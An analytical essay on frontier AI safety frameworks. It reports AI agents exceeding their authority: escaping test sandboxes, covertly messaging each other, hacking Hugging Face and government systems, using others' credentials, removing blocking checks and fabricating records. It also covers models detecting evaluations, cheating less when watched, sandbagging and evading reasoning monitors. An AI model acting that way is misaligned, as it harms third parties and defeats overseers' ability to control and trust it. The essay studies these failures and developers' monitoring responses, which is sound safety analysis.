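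Karnofsky does not name the trial, but one that Hong and colleagues published the same month shows why such evidence is hard to get. They gave 153 novices a series of hands-on laboratory tasks, and some had help from mid-2025 AI models. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. This looks reassuring because the models made no visible difference.

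But if the two groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent four people and five people. A rough 95 percent confidence interval from those counts runs from AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial would have needed more than 600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Its result also applies to models that developers have since replaced. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but it can't show that a 2026 model is safe.

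The best defence of the frameworks is that a developer need not wait for proof, because it can treat an ambiguous result as a warning sign. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. A footnote anticipated a "substantial period" in which the company could not rule out the risk, even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

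The rule worked as an early warning in May 2025, when Anthropic put the safeguards in place before anyone had shown that they were necessary. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would have been much easier to jailbreak for the most worrying uses, but he is unsure whether the improvement was worth all the effort it took.

A precautionary rule of this kind becomes harder to follow as the required safeguards become more demanding. The next level would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also felt that the prospect of such demands was distorting how the company assessed its own models. When the evidence is ambiguous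 and one interpretation would severely damage the company, its evaluators are under pressure to prefer the other.

So early warning is still possible in the grey zone, but the warning will usually be "we can't rule this out". That is enough to justify extra filters on a chatbot, but it may not persuade a company or government to stop.

### When the tests run out

A test can't measure ability beyond the level of its hardest tasks. To estimate a 50 percent time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When few of those remain, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success rate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a very wide confidence interval, and in May 2026 METR then warned about measurements above 16 hours.

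In June, METR got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. If a company had set an alert threshold between such values, the model would have exceeded it by one value but not by another.

The tests that are easy enough to warn a developer early are also the first ones on which models reach full marks. On Karnofsky's question-and-answer tests in biology, for example, a low score is reassuring, but a perfect score doesn't show how far the model still is from being dangerous. A developer who follows Anthropic's precautionary rule would still have to act at that point, so the test still works as a warning, but the developer would not know how large the safety margin is or how much time is left.

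Developers and testers can respond by writing harder tests, as METR did in November 2026. If a new set of tasks raised the longest reliable measurement from 16 hours to 64, the tests would remain usable for two more doublings. That is about eight months at a doubling time of four months, or about six months at 89 days.

The human work required is a bigger obstacle. To measure how long a 64-hour task takes a person, someone has to spend eight working days on it, and a decent average needs several people. For most of its longest tasks, METR had already estimated the time instead of measuring it. Each further doubling of the task lengths covered roughly doubles the human work per task, but extends the tests' useful life by no more than the last doubling did. METR's experience suggests that AI can't yet take over designing the tests.

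Another option is to measure something that has no highest score. For dangers from automated AI research, Google DeepMind allows itself to base the alert on how much AI is already speeding up the company's own work, which is evidence that no outside test could supply. But Stelling and colleagues quote one of the company's critical levels, which a model reaches when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. An alert based on measured acceleration could easily come when that level is reached, or afterward.

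### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test and not in real use, could hide warning signs in two ways. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging. Or it could behave better when observed than at other times, which matters for thresholds that concern a model's willingness to deceive people or get around their controls.

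According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI wrote in early December that models get better at recognising evaluations with every generation. The strongest models notice artificial data, inconsistent replies from their software tools, and obstacles that seem placed to provoke a reaction. A setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. Models can detect even simulations based on real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

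OpenAI had also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

What a model does with the knowledge is less predictable. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in real use. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings it comes across during a long task. For real use, they took similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

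All six models looked less safe in the test than they were in real use, whereas most people worry about the opposite. According to Infobae, their success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test. In 57 to 84 percent of test cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated, compared with 5 to 24 percent of cases in real use.

The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 23 percent of the time, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this explanation with an experiment. Telling a model the right purpose raised its performance substantially and telling it a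 wrong one lowered it substantially, while telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The experiment is the stronger part of the study, because the test cases and real cases were only approximately matched.

A smaller experiment found the more familiar problem of a model behaving better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, describes giving two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent of attempts to 7 percent, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57 percent to 53 percent.

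Fable 5.2 also cheated very little across most of peralice's wider benchmark, and peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. The model then cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. Peralice spent two or three days on this work and calls it very tentative. One task can't establish how a model behaves in general, but this one is a useful example of how a good score could mislead.

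Together, these results are worse for a framework than a consistent bias would be. If every model looked 20 points safer in tests than in use, a developer could subtract 20 points. But the error ran in one direction for OpenAI's six models and in the other for Fable 5.2, and it depended on what the model took the test to be about. A new generation may interpret tests differently, so a developer's correction for the previous generation may not work.

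These experiments tested how models behave, but most capability thresholds concern what a model can do. Neither experiment caught a model hiding a dangerous skill. Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging when GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than before on some of OpenAI's biology tests, but a small drop can have many causes. Developers can also partly counter sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on the tested task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. So far, then, evaluation awareness has undermined tests of whether a model can be trusted more than tests of whether it could help build a weapon.

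A defender of the frameworks can answer that developers have evidence besides staged tests. Infobae reports that OpenAI also watches how models behave during training and in use, including inside the company, and gives auditing agents, which are themselves AI systems, a large amount of computing power to look for failures. Those audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. These are the kind of early, mild failures that the incremental defence relies on.

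Researchers can also study a model's written reasoning and its internal workings. The written reasoning is easier to read but may become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of this reasoning in some tests. Written reasoning can also leave out some of what a model is aware of, and Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already had a good deal of this unstated awareness.

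In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring such behaviour out, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

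This is much better evidence than a score on a test that the model may have recognised. The assessors can compare versions of a model from different points in its training and look at what it did outside staged tests. But OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Mowshowitz considers the access well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Four months is also about one doubling time, so OpenAI may have considerably stronger models by the end of the assessment.

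How early warning signs appear depends on the danger. If an AI model habitually ignores warnings, this will show up in records of its ordinary programming work long before it does great harm, and the developer can correct it then. But for biological weapons, the first clear sign in real use would be someone's attempt to make one.

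## Whether a warning leads to action

In 2026, several companies' AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) broke into computer systems without permission. The companies later published dates for many of these events, which makes it possible to measure how long a developer takes to notice a warning, tell others and respond.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents got into its systems while taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then looked for help with the test on other companies' computers. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation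 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent this, all dated in its technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the agents' improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.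 They let testing resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The first sighting came about 46 days before the break-in, the June alert 14 days before, and the July discovery six days before. Warning signs appeared before the harm, as the first premise of the incremental defence requires, but the second premise failed because they did not lead to enough action.

Poor communication between teams at OpenAI, more than rapid capability growth, kept the warning from leading to action. Some employees had seen the message board in May, but the leaders of the July response did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. A company whose models improved slowly could make the same mistake if its teams communicated this badly. Slower growth would only have given OpenAI more chances to notice before the agents became good enough to break into another company.

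Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its own network, and said so publicly on 21 July.

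OpenAI then moved faster. It stopped the hacking tests immediately, reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. But it found another saved version from the same family still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the earlier delay with tools it already had. It had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. In August it estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The instructions and software that OpenAI gives its models in ChatGPT also cut their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. The worked example allowed 60 days for putting safeguards in place, and a company that has already built them may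 need much less time. But the company has to apply them to models it is still testing, which may be more dangerous than any it has released.

### Incidents found later

Another OpenAI agent had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June while looking for information on public spending on medicines. It opened some private as well as public files, though Australian authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

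OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to report it to the government concerned. The first delay is understandable, since one unauthorised visit to a website is hard to spot among millions of legitimate ones. The second is harder to excuse, even if OpenAI wanted to establish the facts first, because a government can't look for damage or close a security gap until it knows about the incident.

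In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations, in tests going back to April. The earliest breach therefore became public 91 to 120 days after it happened, which includes both the time Anthropic took to find it and the time it took to announce it. These disclosures came soon after OpenAI's, which may have led the other companies to check their own records. If so, a warning at one developer led to action at its competitors, which is how defenders of step-by-step governance hope the industry will learn.

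By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, and the company expected it to take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

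California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the numbers are right, the public had heard about only about a third of the incidents OpenAI had counted. However, no court has tested the allegations, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean a successful attack.

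### A faster alarm and a slow stop

In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for its most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to have no live internet access. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was severe enough for the new rule to apply, the stop took five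 times as long as the rule allows.

Detection was still about a thousand times faster than in July, when 11 days had passed between agents getting onto the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to them. The time from alert to shutdown had fallen much less, from roughly a day to a few hours, because people still had to decide what to do. The 15-minute figure may also make detection look better than it was. OpenAI found similar cases that its monitors had rated as less severe than they should have, and in some cases reviewers had seen that an agent had not obtained the information it was looking for and assumed that it had failed to get out.

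| OpenAI incident | Happened | OpenAI found it | OpenAI told others | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after it began | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Main model shut down by 25 July; training pause announced on 18 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, 54 days later | Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event | Notification, and a continuing review of past activity |
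| Chatbot access in training | 20 September | About 15 minutes later | The public by 25 September, 5 days later | Run stopped in under three hours; wider pause by 25 September |

### How much the companies gave up

OpenAI's first training pause came in stages. It stopped some research use of its frontier models immediately after the July incident, according to an August post by the company. On 18 August it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore heard about the pause 29 days after the attack was traced, but OpenAI had started acting sooner. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The chatbot incident came 23 days later.

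After that incident, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its other frontier models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The 11 days in the title of The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only that model's training run. The wider pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, lasted about six days.

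During that pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

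OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in late September. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the best evidence in the record for the second premise, because a developer gave up a commercial release over a warning in its own tests, without waiting for the model to attack anyone outside the company. According to Inc. Russia (2026), there were reports by November that GPT-6.2 Astra was delayed too, but OpenAI had not confirmed that the incidents were the reason.

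A defender of the frameworks can point to all of this and to how little harm the incidents did. At Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the hacking tests. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents obtained no non-public information in the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, which involved American government websites. The models were powerful enough to reveal the problem but did not cause a disaster, and OpenAI's response took time and money.

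The limited harm at Hugging Face is only partly reassuring, because it depended on the agents' goal, which was to get answers to a test. They had production credentials and full control of at least one server before OpenAI knew they were there. An agent with a more destructive goal could have done far more damage with the same access. Hugging Face deserves credit for shutting the agents out within about two and a half days, but none of OpenAI's safeguards kept the harm small.

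A critic can also point out that OpenAI chose when to pause, how much to pause and when to start again. Outside pressure was slower and weaker. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued four months after the break-in. The White House agreement that major AI companies signed in September is not binding. OpenAI's two pauses were real even though they were voluntary, but they were short. They are little evidence that a company would accept the years-long pause that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's next security level might require.

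### What makes a warning shot persuasive

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In debates about AI risk, a warning shot is an event that shows a danger is real but does little enough harm that people can still respond. Warning shots matter to the incremental defence because people seldom stop a profitable project over a test score, but they might after a real accident.

The behaviour OpenAI saw in June was much like the behaviour that caused widespread alarm in July. Agents were using the same kind of message board and had taken control of a system they weren't supposed to control, but they were still inside OpenAI's network, and staff let the test continue. In July there was an outside victim, who had already gone public and could confirm what had happened. The agents had also written down much of their reasoning, and three outside investigators spent a total of six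 days on OpenAI's premises to form their own view of the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). All of this made the July event much harder to dismiss than a private company log.

Some people still played down the incident. Fortune (2026) ran an article in July with the subheading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". A Hugging Face employee quoted there said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". That is probably true, but the reasoning that OpenAI published a month later doesn't support the idea that the agents didn't know they were hacking. One agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of solving the task. Others recognised the activity as hacking and refused to join in. An agent that knows it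 may be breaking the rules and carries on to finish its task is more worrying than one that doesn't know, even if it has no malice.

OpenAI was inconsistent about how serious its mistakes were. Its summary states that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report published the same day has "could" instead of "should". The report also describes the break-in as an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This may be accurate, but any accident looks like an outlier if one describes its causes in enough detail. The chatbot incident in September involved a different kind of task and no swarm of agents, which suggests the underlying problem was broader.

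Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody feels much of it. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesperson said the state was singling it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". This has some force as a defence against unfair treatment, but it also implies a greater risk, because a problem at every laboratory is harder to fix than a problem at one.

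Politicians may accept that an incident was real and still decide that stopping would be worse. Two days after OpenAI announced its September pause, the Los Angeles Times quoted President Trump as saying the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. A more dramatic incident might change his mind, or it might strengthen the argument that America needs the most powerful systems first.

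Less dramatic warnings seem even less likely to lead to action. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. These warnings were mainly about outsiders obtaining OpenAI's technology, not about agents escaping. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Still, the timing suggests that one public break-in prompted more action than years of complaints, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that companies will act on test results alone.

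### From months to minutes

The Hugging Face incident allows a rough check of the timing condition. The agents broke in about 46 days after the first visible warning. OpenAI took 60 days from the same warning to shut the main model down and 128 days to resume training, on 1 October, with safeguards it considered adequate. The response was therefore too slow to prevent this break-in.

OpenAI's 128-day response might have been fast enough for a more distant catastrophe. If capability doubles every four months, 128 days is slightly more than one doubling. If the May sighting had come two doublings before the same ability reached a catastrophic level, OpenAI would have had 244 days and finished with 116 to spare. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have had 50 days to spare. This assumes that the October safeguards are good enough, which outsiders have not established, and that somebody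 sees the first sign as early as OpenAI's staff did in May.

The recorded delays probably make discovery look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. If OpenAI's review of past activity finds another break-in from June, its delay will be longer than the Medicare one. The agents were also easy to catch in some ways. In early July, they used OpenAI's software service so heavily that it crashed, and they described their plans in plain English. A more capable system might do neither, and OpenAI's faster alarms might then be of little use because they rely heavily on written reasoning.

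A stronger system might also leave less time to respond after an alarm. According to the commentator Dubach's timeline, the agents in the July campaign were running commands with full administrator rights on an outside machine 93 minutes after their first recorded action. In September, OpenAI's staff took longer than that to stop a run that a person had already started to review. The company now wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases, which could cut this step to seconds. People would still have to find out why a model had misbehaved before they could safely restart it. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months.

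## Whether rules and safeguards can be revised fast enough

An AI company can revise the text of its safety framework much faster than it can build new protections. Anthropic amended its policy three times in the spring of 2026, when it still had no realistic way to stop a determined government from stealing its models within the next two years. Step-by-step governance depends on both the rules and the protections staying ahead of AI capabilities.

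### How often the rules change

Anthropic's public history of its policy lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. OpenAI published two versions of its framework before announcing a rewrite in August 2026. Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 of its framework by September 2025, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three companies' definitions of danger.

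| Version | Date | Time since the previous entry | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First policy |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 days | More flexibility, and six months between tests instead of three |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 days | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 days | Narrower security standard |
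| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 days | Complete rewrite |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 days | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 days | More power for the company's oversight trust over external review |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 days | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI Beta | 18 December 2023 | – | First framework |
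| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 days | Two capability levels instead of four |
| OpenAI rewrite announced | 18 August 2026 | 490 days | – |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | May 2024 | – | First framework |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 16 months after 1.0 | – |

Anthropic has released a new version of its framework every 140 days on average, but several of these versions are small amendments. The gaps between its major versions (1.0, 2.0 and 3.0) were 392 and 497 days, and OpenAI's gaps are similar. So each company has rethought its framework roughly every 13 to 16 months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold in 16 months.

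Epoch AI found that the leading AI model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. At that rate, a framework that lasts 16 months has to cover about ten leading models.

That isn't a failure in itself, because a threshold such as "gives a novice a substantial chance of building a weapon" can apply to any number of models, and a new leading model may be only slightly better than the old one. The problem arises when a model approaches a level for which the framework has no usable requirement. Anthropic had left its fourth and fifth safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what such models would be like.

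The rules could change faster than they do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he had pushed for the changes in version 3.0 for about a year and wishes they had come much sooner. One obstacle was that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise by Anthropic, so they saw any loosening as dishonourable. Karnofsky had always thought of it as a first draft, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had expected this reaction.

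Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change for any reason. That is sensible, but outsiders can rarely tell quickly whether a company is changing a policy for good or bad reasons. Promises that are easy to revise are also easy to abandon, so some of the delay that frustrated him is necessary for outsiders to believe a company's promises.

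### Weeks for some safeguards, years for others

Some safeguards can be introduced quickly. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026, and by 7 August it was running new monitoring on all tool use by Astra, its next major model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system in which small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment the model reads or writes), with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. By November, OpenAI was also training its frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models attack the containment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

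This is good evidence for the incremental defence. OpenAI put an expensive safeguard on its most capable model within 18 days of learning what had gone wrong. It could do this because the safeguard is software that runs on OpenAI's own computers, and because OpenAI was willing to pay for it.

Anthropic's safeguards against misuse of its models for weapons took longer. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan with four layers: control over who gets access, filters that check questions and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and rapid fixes for new jailbreaks. It switched on the safeguards in May 2025, about seven months later.

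Much of the work was organisational. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the filters into production systems and keep their cost low, while other staff handled complaints about false alarms, judged requests for exemptions, and made sure partner companies selling the model ran the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and he credits the policy with making them cooperate.

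The earlier worked example allowed only 60 days for building safeguards. If building them takes seven months instead, the total response time rises from 273 days to about 423, slightly more than the 414 days available at the slowest pace considered, a doubling about every seven months. Anthropic did have its safeguards ready in time by its own rules, but it had started building them well before it decided it needed them, and a company that waited for that decision before starting would not have finished in time.

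Security against governments is much harder to achieve. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that the company's old policy would require this protection for its models within two years. Karnofsky thought that was too little time to build it without something like a pause. Anthropic supports his view with a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation. RAND's highest security standard is designed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged this standard "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

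If a safeguard takes two years and development continues in the meantime, the warning has to come while the model is still far below the danger level. With a doubling time of four months, two years is six doublings, so the tests would have to trigger a warning at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous capability. Even with a doubling time of seven months, they would have to trigger it at about one eleventh.

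Anthropic's original margin was sixfold, in effective compute. In its review of the policy's first year, published with version 2.0, the company admitted unusually directly that its framework was relying on continuous growth. The tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, because Anthropic's methods couldn't predict it with confidence. The company thought the risk was minimal for the time being because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

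Karnofsky writes that when the company tried to prepare for the next level, the urgency of the earlier effort was gone. Staff could put resources into projects that were unlikely to succeed, or they could improve security gradually and hope not to need the full standard soon. A pause backed by regulation or, in Karnofsky's words, "slow AI capabilities improvements" might delay that need.

Anthropic is still working on the problem. One goal in its 2026 safety roadmap was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of security. By 2 April, 37 days after publishing version 3.0, it had reported launching them. Launching projects takes less time than getting results from them, and the announcement gives no reason to expect results within two years.

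### From "High" to "Critical" in 208 days

Cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether rules keep up with AI capabilities, because one company has publicly reported its models moving through two of its own danger levels.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced its capability levels to two. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. For hacking, a "High" model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and also during development for a "Critical" one.

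OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" on 5 February 2026. On 7 August, 183 days later, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, 208 days after the first "High".

This is a rare measurement of the time between a warning level and a danger level, which was 208 days. In the worked example, the developer would have needed 273 days to respond and finished 65 days too late. If it had tested every three months, it would have needed 181 days and finished 27 days before the danger level was reached.

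The figure is rough. OpenAI applied the "High" label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached that level, and if it hadn't, the true interval was shorter. A designation also marks when OpenAI decided, and Astra may have had the ability for some time before that. The distance between the two levels is also unknown.

The Astra case suggests that even a rough framework can be useful. OpenAI had written its definition of "Critical" in April 2025, nearly 16 months before needing it. The definition worked as a trigger, and OpenAI restricted its work on Astra and added monitoring without first having to agree on new rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on 3 September with much stronger protections against harmful hacking.

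But OpenAI itself had decided by then that the framework was out of date. On 18 August, Constantin reports, it announced a rewrite because the framework, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it gave rapid progress in its own research as one reason for urgency. It released Astra 16 days after announcing the rewrite. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

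So OpenAI's practice changed faster than its written rules. This is better for safety than the reverse, but outsiders can't hold a company to a standard it hasn't yet written down. OpenAI's safeguards for developing a "Critical" model also weren't ready in advance. It began monitoring all of Astra's tool use only on 7 August, the day after it concluded that the model might already be Critical.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had less to revise. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had a single cyber threshold, roughly comparable to OpenAI's "High", and no equivalent of "Critical". Anthropic had no cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, it named destructive cyberattacks that a model greatly enhances or automates as a danger, but put off deciding on a threshold and safeguards because the right ones were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0, which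 came 19 days after OpenAI's first "High" model. Anthropic continued to test for hacking ability, but no result would oblige it to act.

In 2024 Karnofsky proposed judging companies by whether they resolve the open questions in their frameworks. This revision did badly by that standard, because Anthropic removed an open question without answering it. A threshold might have made no difference to the break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out in misconfigured tests from April onwards. Still, it is hard to see why Anthropic chose early 2026 to stop promising one.

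### When a revision lowers the bar

Under Anthropic's original policy, if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguard was ready, the company would stop. Version 3.0 ended that commitment.

In its place, Anthropic divides its safeguards into two lists. The first contains what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second is a more demanding map from capabilities to safeguards, which it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic publishes its own plans in a roadmap of nonbinding goals and will publicly grade its progress toward them. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report covering the gaps between its actual safeguards and the recommended ones, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. Version 3.1 makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause.

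Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have kept the form of the old policy but defeated its purpose. Instead, it admitted that it could not meet the standard alone, which was more honest.

Anthropic's original plan relied on outside help for some later safeguards, which it expected no single company could put in place alone. It hoped that by the time those safeguards were needed, the dangers would be clear enough for governments to join in. AI capabilities advanced on schedule, but governments did not join in, and Anthropic observes that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

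Karnofsky's defence of the change is mainly about incentives. He argues that goals motivate people when they are ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak safeguards were and security against state attackers was not. A security standard that nobody could meet in time produced little extra security and put pressure on Anthropic's assessments of its own models. He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would help. He thinks some competitors close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and governments would probably see it as a false alarm while the evidence remained ambiguous.

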